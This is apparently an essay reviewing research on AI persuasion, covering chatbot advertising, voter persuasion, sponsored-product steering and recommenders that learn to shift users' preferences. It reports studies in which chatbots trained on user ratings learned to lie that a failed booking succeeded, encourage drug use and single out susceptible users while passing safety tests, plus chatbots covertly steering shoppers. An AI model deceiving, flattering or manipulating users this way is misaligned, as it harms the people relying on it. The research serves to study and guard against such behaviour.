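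In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between advertisements by a language model and advertisements by human experts. The two did about equally well when the advertisements targeted a particular personality. When the advertisements relied on general principles of persuasion, such as authority or scarcity, people chose the AI's version 59.1% of the time. But people can prefer one advertisement to another without wanting the product any more.

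El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed people about AI-written advertisements for a newspaper travel article and also ran the advertisements on Meta's platforms. Some versions were tailored to women, men, young adults or older adults. Tailoring did not significantly increase engagement, which includes likes, comments, shares and saves. Among older adults, 14% of those who saw a version with a tone adapted to their age engaged with it, compared with 19% of those who saw the general version. Men, women and young adults preferred the general version in surveys, but it did not get more engagement from them on the platform. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so the test could easily have missed a difference of less than about five percentage points.

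*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes a much larger test on the social network X, which compared advertisements made by pairs of people with advertisements made by a person and an AI system. The advertisements received 7,546 clicks from nearly five million views, and the two kinds did about equally well.

Clicks don't always lead to purchases. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) measured purchases at an online retailer that used AI to rewrite the product titles in its Google Shopping advertisements. The new titles had no significant effect on sales or on the share of people who bought. The paper suggests this was because the model lacked specialized knowledge of online retail. Noisy sales data would also make a modest improvement hard to detect.

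### Conversations with voters

Most experiments on conversation concern beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Other researchers then applied similar methods to politics. They ask for people's opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot, then compare the change with that in a control group.

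*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved people's preferences by two or three points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of that effect remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that supported her.

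The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in many cases opposition voters moved by ten points or more. *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that about one in ten participants in those countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Rand, a senior author of the research, cautioned that stated voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

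Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Chatbots' effects look much larger, but they were measured as shifts on a preference scale, not as changed votes, and a voter who moves from 30 to 33 on that scale will usually still vote for the same candidate. The chatbot participants had also agreed to take part in a conversation, whereas most voters can ignore a commercial.

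The chatbots in these experiments were most persuasive when they discussed policies and gave specific evidence, so people may have ranked the candidates differently because their beliefs about them changed, rather than because they wanted different things. For example, someone who wants cheaper housing may switch candidates after learning, or being misled about, what each would do, and still want cheaper housing.

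### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest set of experiments tested what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues. On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much various changes added to the effect.

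| Change to the chatbot | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |

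The researchers built the software that picks replies by training a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software chose the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o are roughly the same size and differ mainly in post-training, the training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

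Even a chatbot with no information about a user can adapt to what that user writes. The small effect of personalization in the experiment was therefore the added benefit of giving the chatbot facts such as the user's age and political party. The experiment did not test a system with years of information about someone.

Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. But the most persuasive settings also produced more errors. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to emphasize information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. They estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

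The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model may just make more errors when it produces as many facts as it can.

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of conversing with it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a difference of about three points in each case. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinions by about seven points. Most of the chatbots' advantage over ordinary advertising in these experiments may therefore come from having a reader's attention for a whole argument, which few commercials get.

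*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found even less benefit from conversation. In its American experiments, neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Newer models have outperformed people who persuade others for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 in text conversations about British policy. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI models moved them 4.6 points further, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Professional charity fundraisers who work as canvassers moved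 them by 6.9 points, about six fewer than the AI models.

Most of the AI models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

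This resembles the informative view of advertising, except that the information may be wrong. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims.

Chatbots can be less persuasive when people suspect their motives. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when the researchers had led them to see it as politically biased.

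### From opinions to actions

Chatbots can also influence what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which British adults talked to a chatbot and were then asked to sign real petitions. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral conversation, a persuasive one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

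The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 conditions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second study, the prompt to provide information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign. The prompt that worked best let the chatbot combine several techniques, including asking for a small commitment first and helping people plan when and how to act.

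The chatbot changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but it gained signatures mostly from people who did. It probably got these supporters to act on a desire they already had, as a reminder does, rather than giving them a new one. Signing also takes very little effort, and everyone in the study had agreed to talk to a chatbot for pay.

Donations are a slightly more demanding test. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser increased it by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years, but in this study they had to persuade people by text.

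### How fast the effects fade

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after one month. In September 2026, 2,782 participants in the 2026 study's opinion experiments rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

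About 15% of the chatbots' effect remained after ten months, whereas only about 0.01% would have remained if people had lost 60% of it every month. Perhaps most people soon return to their old opinion, while a few change their minds for good. But the one-month and ten-month results come from different experiments with different models, and the ten-month estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. An advertising campaign that loses 30% of its effect each month, like the coffee brand's, would have about 3% left after ten months, which is the low end of that range. The study therefore cannot show that a chatbot's influence on beliefs lasts longer than an advertisement's influence on sales.

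When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation, whether it had been with the AI or a canvasser.

### A chatbot that recommends sponsored books

A shopping experiment shows how a chatbot might influence demand for particular products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalog of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

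Some participants used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. The others used a chatbot, which in some cases had instructions to steer them toward sponsored books. Afterward, Salvi and colleagues asked whether participants had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average of these scores.

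| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

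Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade people made a very large one. The effect was similar for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The labels and warning did not significantly reduce it.

The chatbots seem to have worked partly by making the other books less attractive. They described sponsored books at greater length and with more enthusiasm, and described the rest briefly or with caveats. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims. A chatbot can change a choice by controlling what a shopper notices and believes about the options, without changing the shopper's taste in books.

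To test how much people valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between people the chatbot had steered and everyone else. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. That is a reasonable reading, but many of the books may have suited these readers about equally well. If so, they lost little by taking the sponsored one and could be content with it without any change in their tastes.

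The same result suggests that the chatbot did not make people want books more. The average book in the catalog cost $7.40, yet most participants preferred the dollar, including those who had just heard the chatbot praise their choice. In Borden's terms, the chatbot had a strong effect on selective demand and no detectable effect on primary demand. However, the experiment was not designed to measure total spending on books and could have missed a small effect.

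When participants learned which books were sponsored and what the study was about, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, which means about one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds. The share fell by only about one point in the search group.

These effects are far larger than those of ordinary advertising on a brand's sales, but the conditions favored the chatbot. Participants had little at stake and saw only the options it showed them, and no competing chatbots promoted other books. If every publisher had its own chatbot, their efforts might largely cancel out, as Marshall thought combative advertising did. But a shopper who relies on a single assistant may hear from only one of these chatbots.

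Better warnings might help people resist manipulation. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental behavior, cites research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a well-timed warning. Such a warning may work better than a label that only identifies a product, because it draws attention to the persuasion itself.

### Advertising inside chatbots

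Companies have begun to sell advertising in AI products, but in a more cautious form than the persuasive chatbot in the experiment. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compiled the companies' own descriptions of their practices as of May 2026:

- OpenAI was testing advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for some users of its free and cheaper "Go" plans. It said that it labels them and that they don't influence the answers.
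- Microsoft showed advertisements below the answers in Copilot, with a short explanation of how each related to the conversation.
- Google placed advertisements above, below and in some markets within its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results.
- Meta said it might use people's conversations with its AI to personalize advertisements on its other platforms.
- Perplexity let American users buy products directly but said that sellers couldn't pay to appear among its related products.
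- Anthropic said that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of advertisements.

Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented system that let advertisers bid to insert sponsored content into the text of an answer. If the companies' descriptions are accurate, most of these advertisements resemble those of the chatbot that placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. That chatbot had no significant advantage over a search engine. But companies can change their policies. Salvi and colleagues point out that some companies now experimenting with advertising had earlier called it a "last resort".

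Sales figures alone don't measure how much these systems influence people. Qiu and Mei cite an analysis of 973 online shops, in which visitors from unpaid ChatGPT links were more likely to buy than visitors from social media advertisements. Someone who asks a chatbot where to buy running shoes probably already wants a pair, so the difference could exist even if ChatGPT persuaded nobody.

Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of commercial influence, from shallowest to deepest: mentioning a product, framing information, redirecting what people do, and shaping their preferences over the long term. They argue that companies and researchers have concentrated on the first level, although the deeper levels matter more for people's autonomy. So far, evidence about the deeper levels mostly shows that some kinds of influence are possible, but not how common or lasting they are.

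### Values and repeated use

The experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) comes closest of these to measuring a change in wants. Some participants talked to a chatbot that favored deontology, the view that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Others talked to one that favored utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences. Participants' moral views moved toward the theory their chatbot favored, and the change was still present two weeks later. By then it had partly faded in the deontology group but had not declined significantly in the utilitarianism group.

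A new moral view can change how a person ranks options even when the facts stay the same. Someone who comes to believe that only consequences matter may prefer a lie that helps a friend to an honest answer that hurts the friend. Changing what people think is right is close to changing what they want, but people often want things they think are wrong. The groups were small, with about 60 people each in the follow-up analysis. The paper interprets the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalized the arguments, but two weeks is a short time to test that.

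*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports another experiment, with 400 people. A reflective conversation with AI raised their intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they might be wrong, by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with a control group. The effect was no smaller after 14 days. The conversation changed how people treat their own beliefs, which could make them either more or less open to later persuasion.

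Both experiments measured how long the effect of an intervention lasts, not the effect of using an assistant every day. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. Its participants discussed the same topic, such as climate change or anxiety about mathematics, with the same AI model over four weeks. Such a study can show whether influence builds up or wears off with repetition. But the topics concern beliefs and feelings, and four weeks is short compared with the years people take to develop tastes in food or loyalty to a brand.

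An assistant could also create a lasting habit without changing anyone's opinion, for instance by getting someone to order takeout several times a week until cooking feels like a chore. People who use a companion chatbot for friendship or romance might come to want the chatbot itself. To test for such changes, researchers would have to randomly vary what an assistant encourages for several months, then take the assistant away and record what people choose.

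## Would a system rewarded for results learn to change its users' wants?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot what to promote. An optimizing system is instead given a target, such as clicks or sales. The software tries actions, measures the target, and adjusts to raise it. If changing users' wants raises the target, the system may learn to do that even though nobody instructed or intended it to. Researchers call the resulting change in wants an induced preference shift.

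### A two-item example

Suppose a music app plays one song a day and scores a point whenever the user likes it. The user always has a 0.5 chance of liking a type A song. For type B songs, the chance starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 each time the app plays one, up to 0.9, as the user gets used to them.

| Songs played | Expected points from A | Expected points from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
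| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

An app that looks only one step ahead always plays A. But B earns more over any horizon longer than three songs, and over ten songs it earns 7.5 points to A's 5. The software can learn this just from records in which people who heard B often went on to like it more, without any concept of a want.

A much weaker influence can also increase the system's total reward if the system is rewarded over a long enough period. If each playing of B adds only 0.01, B overtakes A after 21 songs, or three weeks at one song a day. But if the effect wears off between songs, as most effects of advertising do, B may never catch up.

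Looking only one step ahead isn't a complete safeguard either. Many systems occasionally try an alternative at random to learn from it. If two of those trials happen to play B, B's chance rises to 0.6, and from then on even the app that looks only one step ahead will choose it.

### Simulated readers and voters

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that software scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They used a small game to test whether considering only immediate rewards rules out the second method. In each round, defecting earns the software half a point more than cooperating, but loses it a full point in the next round. Software that considers only the current round should always defect, and with ordinary training it did.

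The researchers then added a common tuning method that trains many copies of the software at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better in later rounds and spread, so the software often ended up cooperating. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but selection among copies favored long-term results. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps whichever version of its feed has the best quarterly figures could select for long-term influence, even if every version is optimized only for the next click.

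Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. Its simulated readers become more interested in any topic the site shows them, and visit more often if they like what they see. The tuning method made the site's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers changed too, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type was left. On a real site, average tastes could shift this way without anyone changing their mind.

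To fix this, the researchers moved the copies between separate environments, so that no copy benefited from changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the game but not on the news site.

In a political simulation, the software's behavior looked more deliberate. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained software to recommend 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A typical simulated left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing posts from the opposing side made simulated users more likely to click on posts from their own side.

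The software learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. It then showed posts from the opposing side, and in the second half it collected clicks by showing posts from the user's own side. It learned to leave centrists alone, since it could not polarize them.

A simple rule that recommended posts at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks as the manipulative software. The manipulation therefore gained little, yet the software learned it again each time the researchers retrained it. This suggests that a small incentive can be enough to produce manipulation, but also that a company might lose little by avoiding it. Studies of real social media users lend some support to the idea that opposing views can polarize people, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the strength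 of that effect in their simulation.

### Detecting a shift before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked how a company could detect whether a new system would shift users' preferences before releasing it. Their simulated users follow a version of Bernheim's theory of chosen preferences, gradually adopting tastes that suit what the system offers. In the simulation, users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so the system gains by moving users toward those tastes.

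The researchers scored what users chose in three ways: by the tastes users had at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the system had recommended items at random.

| System | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans further ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
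| Plans further ahead, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead scored highest when judged by users' current tastes and lowest by the other two standards. Penalizing it for departing from those two standards largely fixed this, but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

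A real company cannot observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the systems in the right order but understated the harm. It estimated that the unpenalized long-term system scored 1.28 when judged by users' initial tastes, but the true score was −0.08.

In all of these simulations, the researchers assumed rather than showed that people's tastes can change in this way. They tested whether software would take advantage of it, and found that ordinary learning methods often do.

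### Why no target is neutral

It may seem that a better target would solve the problem. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the researchers compared eight possible targets for a system whose users can change. Three of them applied to the music app give these totals for ten songs:

| Taste used to score each song | A every time | B every time | Better choice |
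|---|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at that moment | 5.0 | 7.5 | B |
| The user's initial taste | 5.0 | 4.0 | A |
| The user's final taste | 5.0 | 9.0 | B |

Recommenders that maximize long-term clicks effectively score each recommendation by the user's taste at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to scoring by their final taste, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

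Using the initial taste can lock people in, even though it looks safer. If the app first measures the user's taste after B has reached 0.9, it will keep playing B even if the user later tires of it. This target also doesn't always prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

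A stricter target allows influence only if it is at least as good as inaction by every taste the person could come to have. This resembles Benhabib and Bisin's rule that a change must be an improvement by both old and new tastes. If inaction means playing A, the stricter target rules out always playing B, because B scores only 4 by the initial taste. The researchers conclude that all eight targets either risk encouraging undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

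Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably help either. A misleading headline gets a click but makes readers trust the site less later, so rewarding a system for longer-term results gives it an incentive to avoid such headlines. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

### Chatbots trained on user ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models.

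The chatbots started out well behaved, but within a few rounds of training many had learned harmful ways to please users. When a flight booking failed, the chatbot told the user it had gone through. It encouraged drug use when a user was eager for encouragement. If a user was undecided about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the chatbot higher.

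In one version, only 2% of users gave high ratings for harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. It scored about the same as the original chatbot on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a company that checks only average behavior could miss the problem.

Attempts to fix the training had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behavior improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking.

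These results show chatbots gaming ratings more than changing what users want. The user who wanted drugs had wanted them before the conversation, and the one with the failed booking was misled. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training became unstable when the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps. The experiments therefore can't show whether a chatbot would learn to cultivate a taste over several months.

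The problem with ratings has also appeared outside simulations. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

### Have real recommenders changed tastes?

Real recommenders are less single-minded than the simulated ones. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts on social media, where P is the estimated probability of each event:

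score = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

This formula covers only the user's response to the next post. But engineers may choose the weights based on long-term results, and large platforms have begun to use software that plans ahead.

Several trials have randomly varied what real people see. In 2020, David Holtz and colleagues reported that personalized podcast recommendations on Spotify increased listening by about 29% but made each person's choices about 12% less varied. In 2019, Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar found that an online retailer's recommendations based on other customers' behavior concentrated sales on fewer products, even though they could help individuals discover new ones. Both trials show that recommendations change what people choose, but not that they change people's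 tastes, because a recommendation also makes an item easier to find.

Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues came closer to measuring tastes in 2013. They showed people a television program along with a predicted rating that was artificially high or low, and people's own ratings moved toward it. But someone can change their rating without enjoying the program any more or less.

Some trials have tested whether changing people's social media feeds changes their political attitudes. During the 2020 American election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months. People spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In a related trial, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, which also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

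These results are reassuring, but the participants had already used the ordinary feeds for years, and removing a feed may not undo its effects. Germain Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this on X in a trial published in 2026. Switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some of their political opinions to the right over seven weeks, but switching others in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. A recommender can therefore have a lasting effect by changing whom people hear from, whether or not it changes what they want.

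*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) offers more direct evidence about wants. In the study, people talked repeatedly to chatbots that sought a relationship with them to different degrees. It concludes that such behavior can "induce demand for future AI companionship". It also finds that relationship-seeking chatbots are most appealing in a single conversation, which is when developers usually collect the ratings they train on. By training on these ratings, developers could create that demand by accident. But wanting more companionship from a chatbot is a narrower change than acquiring new goals in life.

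None of these trials compared a system that plans far ahead with one that doesn't, so they cannot show how often the incentive in the two-item example operates in practice. Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones. In *SimUSER* (2025), a language model simulated film viewers who saw only action and horror films, and its ratings of those genres rose. The model may just have reproduced what its training data said about the effects of repeated exposure.

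### What users can do

People can also respond strategically to a recommender. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who choose whether to start watching but not how long they keep watching. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes and a more worthwhile one for five. A system that maximizes viewing time will offer the worthwhile video only if the person refuses the tempting one more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now, so it makes sense only for people who look far enough ahead. In the model, people who don't look that far ahead end up serving the system's goal of maximizing viewing time. Even a small effort that signals disinterest, such as an extra click, makes the system much easier to steer.

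Brown argues that today's recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires, their wants about what to want, because clicks are poor evidence of those desires. Someone may click on gossip every evening while wishing they cared less about it. But Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves, especially if users can control what is recommended and see why.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who click less when their opinions drift too far from where they started, which limits the drift. But if recommendations and friends' opinions stay far from a person's own, the chance of clicking falls toward zero, so people protect their opinions by giving up the service. The service may still influence them through their friends.

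### A budget for influence

Another proposal is to limit the system itself. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) suggests capping how far a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline, and how far it may move them in each step.

In the two-item example, a limit of 0.1 per step would have no effect, because no single song shifts the user's taste by more than that. A limit on the total shift can work if it is low enough. If B's chance may rise by at most 0.2, the app can play B only twice. It would then earn 4.9 points over ten songs, less than the 5 from playing A, so it would not play B at all. With a limit of 0.4, it can play B four times and earn 5.2, so it would raise B's chance by the full 0.4.

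Choosing the baseline is harder. In their 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate how tastes would develop without the system. But a music app that chose between A and B at random would play B about five times in ten, which would raise B's chance to about 0.84 on average. Most of the change from playing B every time would therefore count as natural by that baseline, whereas all of it would count as influence if the baseline were the user's initial taste.

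Keeping people close to their initial tastes also has drawbacks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants tied to people's past preferences could slow changes in a society's values. Past choices are also an unreliable record of what people would want on their own. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies.

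Preferences also vary without any outside influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's answers about who should receive a donated kidney were unstable over a few days. A tight limit on preference change would flag many such fluctuations as influence, while a loose one could miss a slow shift. Repeated surveys could help set the limit. *HorizonBench* (2026) asked people to rate the same 52 items seven times and to predict how their ratings would change. Such data could show how much tastes ordinarily vary, although people who already use recommenders cannot provide a baseline free of their influence.

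Influence is easier to measure in a single answer than over a year of use. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as how much a commercial intervention changes the likelihood that a product appears. A company can measure this by running its model with and without the intervention, but it can't rerun a user's last year without the system. It could withhold the system from a random group of people and compare averages, but that could miss a large effect on 2% of users. The comparison would also become less informative as more people used the system, because people without it could still be influenced by friends who used it.

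## What limit does the advertising record set on AI?

Nobody has measured how a year of using an AI assistant changes what a person wants, but we can estimate it indirectly from the advertising record. We can start with the effect advertising has now, suppose that AI makes it much stronger, and then consider whether AI would run into the same limits.

### If AI made advertising ten times as effective

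Suppose AI makes each advertisement worth ten of today's, so that a brand gets the effect of ten times as much advertising for the same money. If the elasticity e stays constant, then

new sales = old sales × 10^e

With an elasticity of 0.02, close to the average that Shapiro and colleagues found for 288 brands, sales rise by about 5%. With 0.12, the older published average, they rise by about 32%, but that average is probably too high.

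If a brand's rivals all get the same tool, part of the brand's gain cancels out. Molinari and Turino's estimate of γ, 0.593, implies that about 41% would remain. Multiplying each elasticity by 0.41 gives a rough figure for growth in the whole category, and the last column allows for the uncertainty in γ.

| Elasticity | One brand has the tool: its sales | All brands have it: category sales | Range for the category |
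|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +5% | +2% | 1% to 3% |
| 0.12 | +32% | +12% | 5% to 20% |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because researchers estimate elasticities from small changes in advertising and a tenfold increase is far larger. Shapiro and colleagues also call their equation an approximation to a fuller model of demand. Molinari and Turino estimated γ for the whole economy, and more of the effect may cancel out between close rivals, such as two brands of cola.

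A model with a maximum effect would give smaller numbers. In Molinari and Turino's model, the effect of goodwill on tastes is θF/(1 + θF), where F is the amount of goodwill, so it stays below 1 however much firms advertise. If advertising has already reached half of that maximum, ten times as much goodwill makes the effect only 1.8 times as large. If it has reached a tenth, the same increase makes the effect 5.3 times as large. The model assumes this maximum rather than estimating it from data, so it is no evidence that AI's influence has one.

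"Ten times as effective" could also mean that AI multiplies advertising's whole contribution to sales by ten. Shapiro and colleagues' formula implies that a typical brand would eventually lose about 8% of its sales if it stopped advertising, so multiplying that contribution by ten would raise its sales by 72%. This second meaning fits a new form of persuasion, while the first fits advertisements that are cheaper or better aimed.

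Conversation may be a new form in this sense. In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, people were 2.7 times as likely to choose a sponsored book when they shopped with a persuasive chatbot as when they used a search engine. At an elasticity of 0.12, a company would need roughly 4,000 times as much advertising to multiply its sales by 2.7. Although the experiment's design favored the chatbot, a formula for the effect of buying more commercials seems a poor guide to the effect of a conversation.

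The arrival of television provides a check on the estimate because it lets researchers compare heavy exposure to advertising with none. Kim found that retail sales grew 3 to 4% more in American counties with television. East Germans who had watched Western commercials spent no more in total, but shifted their spending by up to about 10% toward the most advertised type of product. Thomas's estimates for smoking imply that television increased the number of smokers by 9 to 33%. A range of 2 to 12% is therefore believable for most categories, though habit-forming products may exceed it. Television commercials could not respond to viewers, so this check works best for AI that resembles advertising.

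### Would the same limits apply to AI?

Diminishing returns seem to apply to conversation. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of factual claims. At full speed, the AI models made about 37 claims per conversation and moved opinions 4.2 points further than models limited to about 12. If the claims explain the difference, each doubling adds about 2.6 points, so the next 2.6 points would require about 74 claims per conversation. Bocconi University's *Persuasion at Scale* describes a similar pattern for single messages, where small models already match human writers and larger ones add little. But it notes that the messages were not optimized for persuasion, and that tailoring or repeated conversation might shift the limit.

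Diminishing returns therefore limit what more advertising of the same kind can achieve. They give little evidence about the effect of changing the method, for example by moving from a message to a conversation, or from a single conversation to years of advice.

Rival campaigns limit what any one advertiser can achieve. Competition would limit AI in the same way if every shop, charity and political party had its own persuasive chatbot. But many people may rely on one assistant for most of their questions, and rival sellers could then reach them only through that assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the best models, the companies that build them could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Hayek was confident that no producer could determine what people want because many uncoordinated influences shape their wants,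 which would be less true if one assistant dominated.

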